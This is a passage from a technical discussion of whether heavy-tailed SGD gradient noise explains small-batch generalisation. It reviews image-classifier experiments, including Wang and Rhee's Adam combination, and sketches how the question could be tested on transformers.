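In their CIFAR-10 results, going from large to small batches raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, although the noise was light-tailed. Adding clipped heavy-tailed noise raised it by only another 1.5 points. Heavy tails may be a useful addition to SGD, but they cannot explain the small-batch advantage in these networks, which is what the 2019 theory was meant to explain.

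The unclipped runs also fit poorly with that theory, which did not involve clipping. With unclipped noise of index 1.4, the weights quickly grew without limit. The researchers had to cut the step size to a tenth, train for longer and limit the size of each weight, and accuracy was still poor. This noise was stronger than ordinary SGD noise, so weaker noise with the same tails might still improve generalisation. But the runs show that infinite-variance noise can easily ruin training.

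Wang and Rhee also combined their method with Adam on three wide residual networks. Accuracy rose by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.1 to 2.9 points on CIFAR-100. They had tuned the training settings for Adam alone, which makes the gains more impressive. But the combined method takes an extra SGD-like step after every Adam step, using two more minibatches. In that step, the random multiplier Z scales the whole minibatch gradient instead of just its noise, so before clipping the average step is about 2.75 times as long as an ordinary SGD step. Isolating the effect of the tails would require a comparison with Adam plus an equally long step without Z.

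### Transformers

All of these experiments used image classifiers, mostly on small images, so their results may not carry over to transformers. In language models, rare words can make gradient noise come in bursts, so replacing it with Gaussian noise could change training more than it did in ResNet-18. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2019 paper on attention models by Zhang and colleagues, who found that heavy-tailed noise can harm training and that clipped SGD sometimes performs much better. That finding doesn't establish how heavy tails affect performance on unseen text once training has succeeded.

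Wu and colleagues' exact swap is impractical for a large language model because every step would require a pass over the whole training set. Cheng and colleagues' method needs only three minibatches per step. One could train a transformer with larger batches, add noise to restore the covariance of small-batch training, and compare its loss on unseen text with that of a small-batch run at the same training loss. Clipping would have to affect both runs equally, since it could otherwise change the covariance that the experiment is meant to hold fixed.
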